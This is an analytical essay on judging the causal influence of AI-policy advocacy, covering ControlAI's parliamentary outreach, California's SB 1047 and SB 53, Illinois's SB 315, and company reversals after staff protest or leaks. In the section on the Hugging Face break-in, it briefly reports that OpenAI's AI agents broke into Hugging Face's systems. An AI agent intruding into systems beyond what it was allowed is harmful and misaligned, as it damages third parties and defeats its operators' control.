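ControlAI's best evidence of its influence is the signatures on its statement. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that 125 parliamentarians had signed by May 5, 2026. Nearly half of the parliamentarians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. Someone who hears the argument for the first time in a briefing and then signs was quite probably persuaded by it. However, politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction may be easier to persuade than those who decline. The statement also asks the government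 to deliver on an existing promise of binding regulation, which makes it easier for members of the governing party to sign.

Members of Torchbearer Community wrote the assessment. Their group collaborates with ControlAI, and some of ControlAI's staff helped to found it, a conflict of interest they declare. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank its recruitment at or near the top for speed, but the ranking depends on who is counted. The 125 politicians ControlAI recruited include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and roughly half of the other 93 sit in the Lords. That leaves about 47 MPs in 16 months, or three a month. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, or seven a month, although it started with far more public support.

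lgonza also counts at least 530 ministerial meetings between the British government and the AI industry or its allies over roughly the same period, against about one for ControlAI. The authors grant that meetings alone don't prove undue influence. The comparison also makes ControlAI's results look more impressive, so campaigners have a reason to stress it even when, as here, the numbers come from official records.

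In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. According to lgonza, ControlAI had input into the drafting. As with the French center's claim about the threshold question, an evaluator should ask to see the drafts. But the threshold question is in a finished document, while the House had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment appeared.

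### Rules for discounting

A claim that goes against the speaker's interest should count for more. Lord Hunt's thanks to ControlAI are stronger evidence than ControlAI's own statement, because politicians usually prefer to look independent. They aren't much stronger, since thanking people who helped is also good manners. The French center's admission that it was absent from most of the rooms is more credible than anything it says about the rooms it was in. The evaluator still has to consider what the audience rewards. The essay's readers value candour about uncertainty, so the admission may have done the center little harm.

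A specific claim should count for more than a general one, mainly because a false specific claim is riskier to make. "We added a question on thresholds" could have turned out to be wrong, as the part about whistleblowers partly did, while "We advise at the highest levels" is almost too vague to be wrong. But a specific success may be one of very few, and officials may already have wanted the change, so the evaluator should ask for the full list of suggestions, including those that were not adopted.

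Finally, the shares of credit that the parties claim should not add up to more than 100%. Suppose an evaluator asks three parties how much of the threshold question was due to them, and the center answers 70%, OECD staff 60% and a company in the pilot 40%, for a total of 170%. It is better to ask each party to divide the credit between the other two, and to give those answers more weight, than to divide each claim by 1.7. Dividing by 1.7 brings the total to 100% but still gives the most credit to whoever claimed the most. This check applies only to shares, because two parties can both be right that the change would have failed without them, as with the bill that needed both votes and a text.

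It also helps to look for people who could claim credit but have not. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, July 2026) describes the former MP Luciana Berger, now in the Lords, as leading the push for such recognition through ControlAI. That account alone would suggest that a politician was using a group, whereas the impact report alone would suggest that the group was persuading politicians. An evaluator who wanted to divide the credit would have to interview both Berger and the group.

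### When secrecy is the method

The lack of a public trace is weak evidence against private influence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an adviser caused a change and, if they did, a 10% chance that their influence left a public trace. Finding no trace should lower the 30% only to about 28%. If a public campaign also started at 30%, but had a 90% chance of leaving some trace of its effect on the decision, finding none should lower the estimate to about 4%.

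When an adviser's work leaves no trace, a claim that it caused a change is hard to refute, and for that reason should be treated as weak evidence. The adviser can exaggerate, or be honestly mistaken, without anyone noticing. An adviser who only had a meeting may be almost as likely to claim success as one who caused the change, so the claim should only slightly raise the estimated probability that the adviser caused it.

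The French center's co-founder guesses that perhaps 90% of the policy work done in government is largely invisible. Even if that is right, the figure doesn't show how much of that work changes anything or who does it. After accepting the edit, the commenter added that invisible work attracts no criticism and its failures stay hidden, so nothing corrects an adviser who is doing it badly. An evaluator who hears only about an adviser's successes also lacks information about the failures.

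Advisers can make their claims easier to test without giving up their privacy. They can leave a dated copy of each memo with a trusted third party before the decision. Afterward, an official can confirm or correct the adviser's account in confidence. The evaluator can then publish a judgment without naming the official, though readers will have to trust the evaluator's description of the evidence.

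## Comparing states and countries that faced the same pressure differently

Documents and witnesses can show how officials reached a decision, but not what those officials would have done without the campaign. Researchers can estimate that from a comparison case, such as a similar state that had no campaign or the same state a year earlier. The estimate is less reliable if the comparison case also differs in other ways that could have affected the decision.

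### Four kinds of comparison

The simplest method compares **most-similar cases**. If two states have the same party in power, similar industries and similar bills, and only one had a campaign, the campaign might explain why only that state passed its bill. This assumes the states don't differ in any other way that matters, which is never quite true.

A **before-and-after comparison** removes many of those differences, because a state's constitution and economy change slowly. It assumes instead that nothing else relevant changed in the meantime, which is hard to believe about AI. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* cites counts showing that state AI bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, so nearly any campaign that ran in those years could point to an increase.

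**Difference-in-differences** combines the two methods. Suppose campaigners work in 20 states and ignore 20 others, and an evaluator counts the states where a committee votes on a frontier AI bill.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a campaign | 4 (20%) | 10 (50%) | +30 points |
| States without one | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) | +20 points |

The estimated effect of the campaign is the difference between the two changes:

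(50 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 10 percentage points.

Someone comparing only before and after would have credited the campaign with all 30 points. But 20 of those points also appeared where nobody campaigned, so they probably had another cause.

The method assumes that, without the campaign, votes would have risen by the same amount in both groups of states. Campaigners tend to pick states where support is already growing, which makes the estimate of the campaign's effect too high. The assumption also depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or proportional terms. Votes rose 2.5-fold in the campaign states and threefold in the others, so someone who expected equal proportional growth would conclude that the campaign had slowed the increase.

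**Synthetic control** compares one place with a blend of others when no single place resembles it closely enough. Suppose California passed eight AI laws a year, New York ten and Washington five. A blend of 60% New York and 40% Washington also gives eight. After a campaign in California, California passes 14 a year, New York 12 and Washington six. The blend now gives 9.6, so the campaign added an estimated 4.4 laws a year. This assumes that the blend would have kept matching California without the campaign, and that the campaign had no effect in the other two states.

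Synthetic control requires a long record from before the campaign. No state had a law on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI before 2025, so every blend of states matches California's earlier record perfectly, and that record can't show which blend is the best comparison. For these laws, an evaluator must rely mostly on the first two methods and a few cases.

### Three bills in two states

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. It would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in September 2024. By then, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition, San Francisco Public Press reported.

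Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener used their recommendations to expand a smaller bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has much the same core but adds audits.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | SB 315, Illinois |
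|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Scott Wiener | Scott Wiener | Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech |
| Companies | OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international frameworks to count; trade groups wanted changes | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it; trade groups objected to the audits |
| Advocates | Encode AI and other safety groups supported it | The Secure AI Project co-sponsored it; a large union and several safety groups supported it | Secure AI helped shape it |
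| Governor | Gavin Newsom | Gavin Newsom | JB Pritzker |
| Decision | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, July 6, 2026 |
| Final strength | Outside audits, a kill switch and stricter liability | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; fines up to $1 million; no audits | Similar duties plus annual outside audits from 2028; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### One governor, two decisions

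The two California bills had the same author and went to the same governor, so the contrast shows at least that Newsom did not oppose every law on frontier AI. But it can't separate the effect of the bill from the effect of the year, because the two bills reached him in different years.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bill with audits | Vetoed | Never reached him |
| Milder bill without audits | Never reached him | Signed |

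Who deserves credit for the law depends on why Newsom signed it. If he signed because the bill was milder, the lobbyists who weakened it may also have made it possible. But if he signed because of the timing, in 2025, he might have accepted a stronger bill, in which case the concessions gained nothing.

The year probably mattered. By September 2025 Newsom had a report from his own experts, and the US Senate had voted 99–1 against stopping states from regulating AI. He also had a political motive he had lacked a year earlier, before Donald Trump returned to office. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) describes Newsom as a 2028 presidential contender who is positioning himself as Trump's opposite on AI.

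Connecticut looks like a second case of the same thing, but it has the same flaw as the first because the compromise there also came later. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a separate AI framework nearly passed there in 2024 under a veto threat, and that lawmakers later reached a compromise with Governor Ned Lamont on a bill that includes rules for frontier models. A record of what Newsom's staff thought of the stronger draft of SB 53 in July 2025 would be more useful, since it would help fill one of the empty cells.

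A committee strengthened that draft in July, although the state Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the draft's last weeks, in late August and early September, legislators deleted the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the duty to report theft of a model's core code to cases of injury or death.

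The experts' report can't explain why transparency rules became law and outside audits didn't, because San Francisco Public Press lists both among its top recommendations. The rules that passed mostly required companies to do what they had already promised to do voluntarily, so industry resistance better explains the difference. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's announcement, credits the report but doesn't mention the missing audits.

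It is less clear who removed them. Wiener's spokesperson said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but the senator's office would not say who had asked for which edit. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that industry opponents of SB 53 were making their case mostly in Wiener's office, whereas a year earlier they had attacked SB 1047 loudly in public.

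Opposition was loud before the veto and quieter before the weakened law. That fits the formal model in *Lobbying, inside and out*, which links heavy inside lobbying to compromise. But the causation could run the other way, because a milder bill gives its opponents less reason to fight in public.

People who campaigned for SB 1047 in 2024 may deserve some credit for SB 53 in 2025, even if they did nothing in 2025. Newsom commissioned the report when he vetoed SB 1047, and it became the basis for SB 53. Counting 2024 as a failure for advocates and 2025 as a success would therefore also be too simple.

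### Why Illinois kept its audits

Advocates from the Secure AI Project worked on both SB 53 and SB 315, and the trade group TechNet took part in talks on the first and objected to the audits in the second. Neither group's presence can explain why audits survived only in Illinois. (Both may still have mattered in both states. A comparison can't detect the effect of anything the cases share.)

The clearest difference is what the leading companies wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 as it went through the Illinois legislature (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), and it passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. In California, only Anthropic had publicly backed the bill. The contrast suggests that trade groups have trouble removing a clause when the largest companies it covers don't mind it.

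But the companies' support also needs explaining. OpenAI may have endorsed a bill it expected to pass anyway. In April 2026 it was backing a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) described as giving near-total protection from liability in exchange for a very weak requirement. The audits are also fairly modest. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. A company that already follows its framework gives up little by agreeing to such an audit.

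Chance could also explain why Illinois's audit requirement became law, without anything special about the state. Four bills contained outside audits at some stage: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of becoming law with its audits intact, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

An evaluator should also look at states where nothing passed. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list bills on catastrophic AI risks in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and Michigan's included an outside auditor. If advocates worked as hard for Michigan's bill as they did for Illinois's and it stalled, that would be evidence that they weren't decisive in Illinois.

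### Why the cases are not independent

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws, but that is weaker evidence than three separate decisions would be. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's SB 53, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), found that Illinois's law closely tracks both. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, also reproduces California's text. If a campaign produced California's law and the other states mostly followed California, the campaign had one success that spread, though local advocates in each of the other states may still claim a separate one.

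Copying can also make a campaign look weaker than it was. In the example with 40 states, suppose three of the six votes in states without a campaign happened only because legislators there copied bills from the campaign states. Without the copying, the share in those states would have risen from 10% to 15%. The campaign's effect in its own states would be (50 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 25 points, more than double the original estimate of 10.

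Companies also plan across several states. In 2025, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, spoke favourably of efforts in Congress to block state AI laws. A year later the company was helping to write such laws, as Forlini (2026) describes in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. Lehane has said that the company now aims to pass a series of similar state laws, according to the law firm Akerman. A company with that plan might accept audits in Illinois to get the same definitions everywhere, or to improve its case for a federal law. If so, we could learn little about Illinois politics from the audits.

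The federal government has put pressure on every state at once. Congress considered a ban on state AI rules in 2025, and that December Trump signed an order that led to a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. This pressure may lead states to copy each other. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that aligned laws in California and New York might be harder to override.

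Colorado faced the same threat and repealed its 2024 law on discrimination by AI before the law took effect, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued and the federal government joined the case. Pritzker signed SB 315 despite the threat. The contrast shows that federal pressure alone didn't determine the outcome, but it shows little else, because the laws covered different things and Colorado's governor had doubted that state's law from the start. Akerman thinks Colorado might well have repealed the law without the lawsuit.

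### The Hugging Face break-in as a common shock

Every government learned at about the same time that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. A common shock like this makes before-and-after comparisons misleading, since any campaign running that summer would seem to have succeeded. But it also makes governments easier to compare with each other. If policy moved as much where advocates were absent as where they were active, the incident is the better explanation.

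The Hugging Face break-in can't have caused the Illinois law. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, and the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the hacking to between July 9 and 13. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so its staff might have known of a problem before the public did. But the company had already told Illinois senators in April that it was open to coordinated state laws.

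Officials in very different positions then reacted within weeks:

- On August 3, a House committee asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for a briefing, as Reuters reported in *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach* (2026).
- On August 10, California legislators held a hearing, and the Office of the Governor of California (2026) announced an AI-focused cyber defence initiative. The state's attorney general also opened an investigation.
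- In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI. One of them was Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who later led a hearing on rogue AI.
- That same month, Governor Hochul floated her shutdown requirement for New York.

The break-in is clearly the best explanation for the attention. These officials belong to different parties and represent very different places, and their letters and hearings were about the break-in itself. A campaign in Sacramento is unlikely to have prompted a letter from a House committee.

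Showing that advocates were absent is harder. Safety groups work in Washington, Sacramento and Albany, and Kapko (2026) notes in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley used recent warnings about AI's existential risk to support his inquiry. The incident may have given him the opportunity to open the inquiry, and other people's warnings may have supplied part of his argument.

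The responses also differed, and a shock common to all of them can't explain why. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause, while other senators at his hearing worried that slowing AI would give China the lead. Newsom's office focused on cyber defence. Wiener and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, called for slower development at frontier companies. Each seems to have favoured a remedy that suited their existing views or powers, and earlier advocacy may have shaped some of those views.

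Most of these steps were also easy to take. Hearings and investigations don't bind developers, and the break-in exposed a gap that legislators could have closed. A California official testified that the break-in had not met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill. Newsom's spokesperson replied only that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

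OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in they called for a stronger SB 53. The company's position was already shifting, since it had supported audits in Illinois that spring. Comparing its positions before and after the break-in would therefore overstate the incident's effect.

The 2027 legislative sessions will provide a better test, because most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by the time of the attack and could not respond with a law. An evaluator could sort states now by whether safety groups have staff or allies there, then count the frontier AI bills that advance in each group in 2027. If the counts rise by similar amounts, the attack is probably the main cause. If the count rises only in states where safety groups have staff or allies, incidents may lead to bills only where advocates are ready to use them. Bills that copy another state's text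 should be counted separately, because copying would blur the comparison.

### The EU and Britain

The EU has binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Britain still has no AI bill, although its government had promised binding regulation and ControlAI had signed up 125 British parliamentarians by May 2026. Many of the same companies lobbied both. This comparison isn't enough on its own to show that ControlAI's kind of advocacy doesn't work.

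The timing makes that conclusion doubtful. The European Commission proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and more than three years before ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers. On the American issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, policy had changed in only 41% of cases after four years. The lack of a British law two years after the briefings began is therefore weak evidence that they failed.

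The EU and Britain also differ in ways that have little to do with advocates. The Commission had a reason to propose common rules before EU countries wrote 27 different sets, while Britain had left the EU and could try to attract companies with lighter rules. Britain also set up a government institute to test advanced models, which a comparison of binding laws would leave out. The contrast still supports two limited conclusions. Briefing many legislators is not enough to produce a law within two years, and a government can begin writing one without a campaign like ControlAI's.

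Adding more cases like these is of limited help, and an evaluator might learn more from a single dated email from Newsom's office than from another ten states. The table of American bills has six rows. Even if each row were a simple yes or no, five possible causes would give 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and three bills can cover at most three of them. Many different explanations will fit three cases perfectly. A comparison can rule out a claim that a single factor always decides the outcome, as Newsom's two decisions rule out the idea that he would never sign such a law. It can also point to documents worth finding, such as the request to delete SB 53's audits. It can't support a figure for how much of a law was due to advocates.

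## Judging company reversals after staff protest or press exposure

When a company drops a policy days after a protest or a press article, an evaluator can often guess what would have happened otherwise more accurately than any comparison between states allows. The old policy is on record, the protest or article has a date, and the gap is usually too short for an election or a new competitor to intervene.

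Tencent, a Chinese technology company, offers unusually clear evidence of staff protest causing a reversal. On November 26, 2026 it told staff that from January they would use its own AI model by default and would need to apply for a quota to use any other. Employees filled an internal forum with examples of work the limits would disrupt. On December 4 the company scrapped the plan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Just Apologized to Employees* (2026). In its notice, Tencent admitted that the human resources team in charge had done too little research and had failed to respect employees' choices. The company still wants staff to favour its own models, so a change of goals doesn't explain the reversal.

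### The timing test

Suppose Tencent would have dropped the plan anyway, on a random day in the year after the protest. The chance of that day falling within the first eight is 8/365, or about 2%. If half of successful protests work that fast, the eight-day gap favours the protest as the cause by about 23 to 1. The chance of the day falling within the first 60 is 16%, so even if 80% of successful protests work within 60 days, the ratio for a 60-day gap is only about 5 to 1.

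These ratios are too high for most real cases. Staff often protest, and sources often leak, when they know that a decision is already in doubt. A company in the news also nearly always has a recent protest or story that could look like the trigger. If embarrassing stories about a company appear at random, once a week on average, there is a 68% chance that at least one appeared in the eight days before any given decision. It is therefore safer to start with what the protesters asked for and check whether the company did it than to look back from a reversal for the nearest protest.

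An evaluator should also make four checks:

1. Find out whether the company had already planned the reversal, by looking for drafts, missed deadlines or instructions from before the trigger.
2. List what else happened between the trigger and the reversal.
3. Compare the old and new policies line by line, because a company can apologise at length and change very little.
4. Go back a year later, and again after a change of government or leadership, to see whether the new policy survived.

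### Greg Brockman and the super PAC

Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked the RAISE Act's sponsor, said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They gave the first $25 million. In February 2026 the group told the New York Times that the rest would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had not arrived by the end of June.

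*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages, credits staff with the change. On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's politics. Ten days after OpenAI published the post, Brockman, the company's president, wrote to staff on Slack. He told them he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and it came out only when the Times obtained the message and reported it on September 30.

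The message is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about staff discontent, since he wrote it at the time and for colleagues. But those colleagues were the people who were upset, so he had a reason to present the decision as a response to them even if he had made it earlier for another reason. He also didn't tell them when he had made the decision.

The missed deadline suggests that Brockman may have lost enthusiasm for the super PAC before the main confrontation with staff. *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, published by Transformer, reports that employees pressed OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, about the group at a tense meeting in May. The second payment was already at least a month late by then. Employees may have been complaining earlier, since the company was already discussing the subject in February, when Lehane sent them a memo explaining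 that OpenAI itself would not give to political action committees (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, CNN). The best-known protest was seven employees' donation of more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). That news broke in July, a month too late to have influenced Brockman's message.

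There are several other possible reasons:

- Brockman had his own doubts. In a May interview he said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.
- Customers were objecting too. By mid-June the organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Brockman had also given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump.
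- The group could manage without him, since it had $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz.
- OpenAI's positions were moving away from the group's. That spring it dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed SB 315.

The last of these may itself be an indirect result of staff pressure, because employees had also objected to the liability bill. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers said they had helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson answered that its positions are driven by what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

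Some invented numbers help to weigh the two main pieces of evidence. The starting estimate is a 40% chance that the staff's protests in May stopped the second payment and a 60% chance that Brockman had lost interest for other reasons. The Slack message might be 70% likely if the protests stopped the payment and 35% likely if he had lost interest, a ratio of 2. The missed March deadline might be 40% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second, a ratio of 0.5. The two ratios cancel out and leave the estimate for the protests at 40%. If staff turned out to have been protesting already in January, the missed deadline would no longer count against the protest explanation, and the estimate would rise to 57%. Slack messages from the first three months of 2026 would therefore be more useful than further quotations from June.

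This evidence doesn't show that staff forced OpenAI to reverse its decision, though they probably contributed. The Guardrails Alliance says pressure from inside and outside the company led to the reversal, but its statement adds little evidence because the group gains donors if people believe it.

Staff have a better claim to the blog post. They asked for clarity about the super PAC in May and got it on June 1. In substance, though, they got less than it seemed. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) declares that no outside political group speaks for the company and criticises advocacy groups that fake grassroots support. The statement that OpenAI had given nothing to super PACs matched what Lehane had told staff in February. The post left out Lehane's part in advising on the group's creation. It also came a month after the head of an affiliated group had told Transformer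 by text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. (Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money.)

Withholding the $25 million may have made little difference to the elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays an Intercept analysis that found the group's network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and reported $34 million in hand. A group with $34 million unspent would probably have campaigned in much the same way with $59 million. The money might still have mattered in a later election, and Brockman, who withheld it only "at this time", could still give it then.

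### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been promoting proposals for regulating frontier AI since June 2026, and it turned some of them into a draft federal bill for a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential draft on Friday, October 16. A spokesperson defended its contents that day as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). By Monday Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had conceded that part of the draft was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

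The part in question was preemption, the legal term for a federal law overriding state laws. This is unrelated to the causal pre-emption in the example of the two rock throwers. Safety advocates had also objected to much else in the draft, which they compared with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) sets out most of the objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

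| Objection | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks | It will rewrite the preemption wording |
| The evaluators who check companies need no licence and can certify themselves | No promise to rewrite |
| To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which must weigh the harm of blocking it but not the harm of failing to | No promise to rewrite |
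| Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | No promise to rewrite |
| Anthropic should not have circulated a bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act | The draft puts existing proposals into legal language and omits some things the company wants |

Cimino suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections, which is not the same as accepting them. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino addressed particular concerns at the margin and missed the central problem. Hashim found that the draft mostly handled state laws as the FRONTIER Act did, apart from the extra limits on legislatures and courts. Even the concession on preemption is vague, because "not precise enough" could mean that Anthropic will remove those limits or only that it will word them more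 carefully.

Anthropic might have revised the wording without the leak, since drafts change and the congressional offices could have asked for the same correction in private. The concession also fits the company's earlier position. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June the company had urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. But if a revision was already under way on October 16, it is odd that the spokesperson defended the draft without mentioning one.

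The leak and the criticism together very likely caused the public promise, but it is less certain that they will have caused whatever change follows. Neither would have been enough alone. The advocates would have had nothing to object to without the leak, and if they hadn't objected, Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, would have had no backlash to report. The person who gave Politico the draft deserves as much credit as anyone, but may never be able to claim it.

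An advocacy group could truthfully tell donors that it helped make Anthropic promise to rewrite its bill. But it would mislead them if it left out that the promise covered one objection in five, probably the easiest for the company to accept. The next draft will be better evidence than the promise, and it will matter only if somebody in Congress uses it.

### Earlier reversals

The table compares these cases with five older ones. When a case has more than one plausible trigger, the table gives more than one count of days.

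| Reversal | Trigger | Days | Main rival cause | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google won't renew its Project Maven contract (2018) | Press report on its AI for military drone footage, then a staff letter | 87 from the report, 58 from the letter | The contract was small and due to end in 2019 | Google let the contract lapse, but removed its pledge not to build AI weapons in 2025 |
| OpenAI releases former staff from non-disparagement agreements (2024) | Vox report | 6 | Legal risk, and a fix that Altman said had already begun | No known return at OpenAI |
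| OpenAI keeps its non-profit in control (2025) | Open letter to two state attorneys general | About 13 from the letter, 129 from the original plan | The attorneys general could go to court to block the plan | The non-profit kept formal control when the restructuring closed that October |
| Microsoft cuts off some services to an Israeli military unit (2025) | Guardian investigation | 50 | Breach of Microsoft's terms, and worried investors | One unit only, which had reportedly moved its data already |
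| OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract (2026) | Criticism from users and staff | 3 | Customers leaving for Anthropic | Outsiders can't see how the Pentagon applies the new wording |
| Brockman gives no more to the super PAC (2026) | Staff criticism, including the May meeting | Under 42 from the meeting | His own doubts, and a payment already late | "At this time" |
| Anthropic promises to revise its draft bill (2026) | Leak to Politico | 3 or fewer | Ordinary redrafting | A promise only |
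| Tencent drops limits on outside AI models (2026) | Staff posts | 8 | None obvious | Too early to tell |

Project Maven is the case campaigners cite most, and the protest did have some effect. About 4,000 employees signed the letter and around a dozen resigned. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The pledge lasted more than six and a half years, which is long for a voluntary commitment, but the Pentagon continued the drone programme with other contractors. Judging the protest at a single date can mislead, because the pledge would have looked permanent in 2019 and the protest might look like a failure in 2025. It seems fairer to credit the protesters with the years the pledge was in force, minus however long Google would have stayed out of weapons work without them.

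Vox reported on May 17, 2024 that OpenAI could take away departing employees' vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticise it. The next day Altman apologised and wrote that the company had already been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month. He had the most to gain from that claim. It may be true of the forms for people who left later, but it would not explain why, the following week, OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements they had already signed. Draft forms from April would show how much of the change was under way before the Vox report.

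In May, OpenAI scrapped its plan to spin out the for-profit company (Fortune, 2025). It credited civic leaders and its discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Their involvement is a rival explanation to the open letter, but the letter also asked them to act, so if it worked, it probably worked through them. Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan since at least the end of 2024, though, months before the letter appeared. To credit the letter, an evaluator would need evidence that it changed what one of the two offices demanded.

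Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year when it announced, in May 2025, that it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Fifty days later Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian. His thanks and the order of events both suggest that the article triggered the decision. But protesters had occupied Smith's office a month before the decision, and Microsoft had fired some of them, so it had good reason to credit a journalist instead. The year of protest may also be part of why the company took the article so seriously.

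### Protests and exposures that changed nothing

A list of reversals can't show how often protest or exposure works, because it leaves out the cases where the company didn't change course. Nobody has counted all the comparable protests and exposures. Eight reversals would be a success rate of 50% if there had been 16 such cases, but only 5% if there had been 160.

Failed protests are easy to find, at least when they were public. In 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract to supply the US Army with headsets, and it refused. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. About 200 staff at Google DeepMind signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military work. Less than a year later Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Press exposure can fail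 too. In June 2025 Fortune covered concerns about Sam Altman's leadership that had been collected in a long public dossier, and Altman still runs OpenAI.

Looking only at reversals leaves out the protests that changed nothing, and a large share of those are resignations. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two resignations from the same week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, warned as he left that the world was in peril, but he made no demand that the company could have met. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and OpenAI went ahead with the ads.

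The most useful example of failed pressure happened at OpenAI in the same week as one of the successes. On the day that Vox published its report on exit agreements, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-head of the team working on controlling very advanced AI, accused the company of putting safety behind "shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, a commitment that Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, describes as broken. The company disbanded the team. It set up a board committee on safety 11 days later, but it didn't restore the team or its computing power. OpenAI gave way on the exit agreements but not on computing power, although the executives, the week and many of the critics were the same. The obvious explanation is cost, since releasing people from agreements that might not have stood up in court cost the company much less than a fifth of its computing power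 would have.

The table shows the same pattern, with the fastest reversals over a staff quota, exit forms and the wording of documents. An evaluator should therefore be more careful about crediting protest, since a company might make such easy changes for many reasons.

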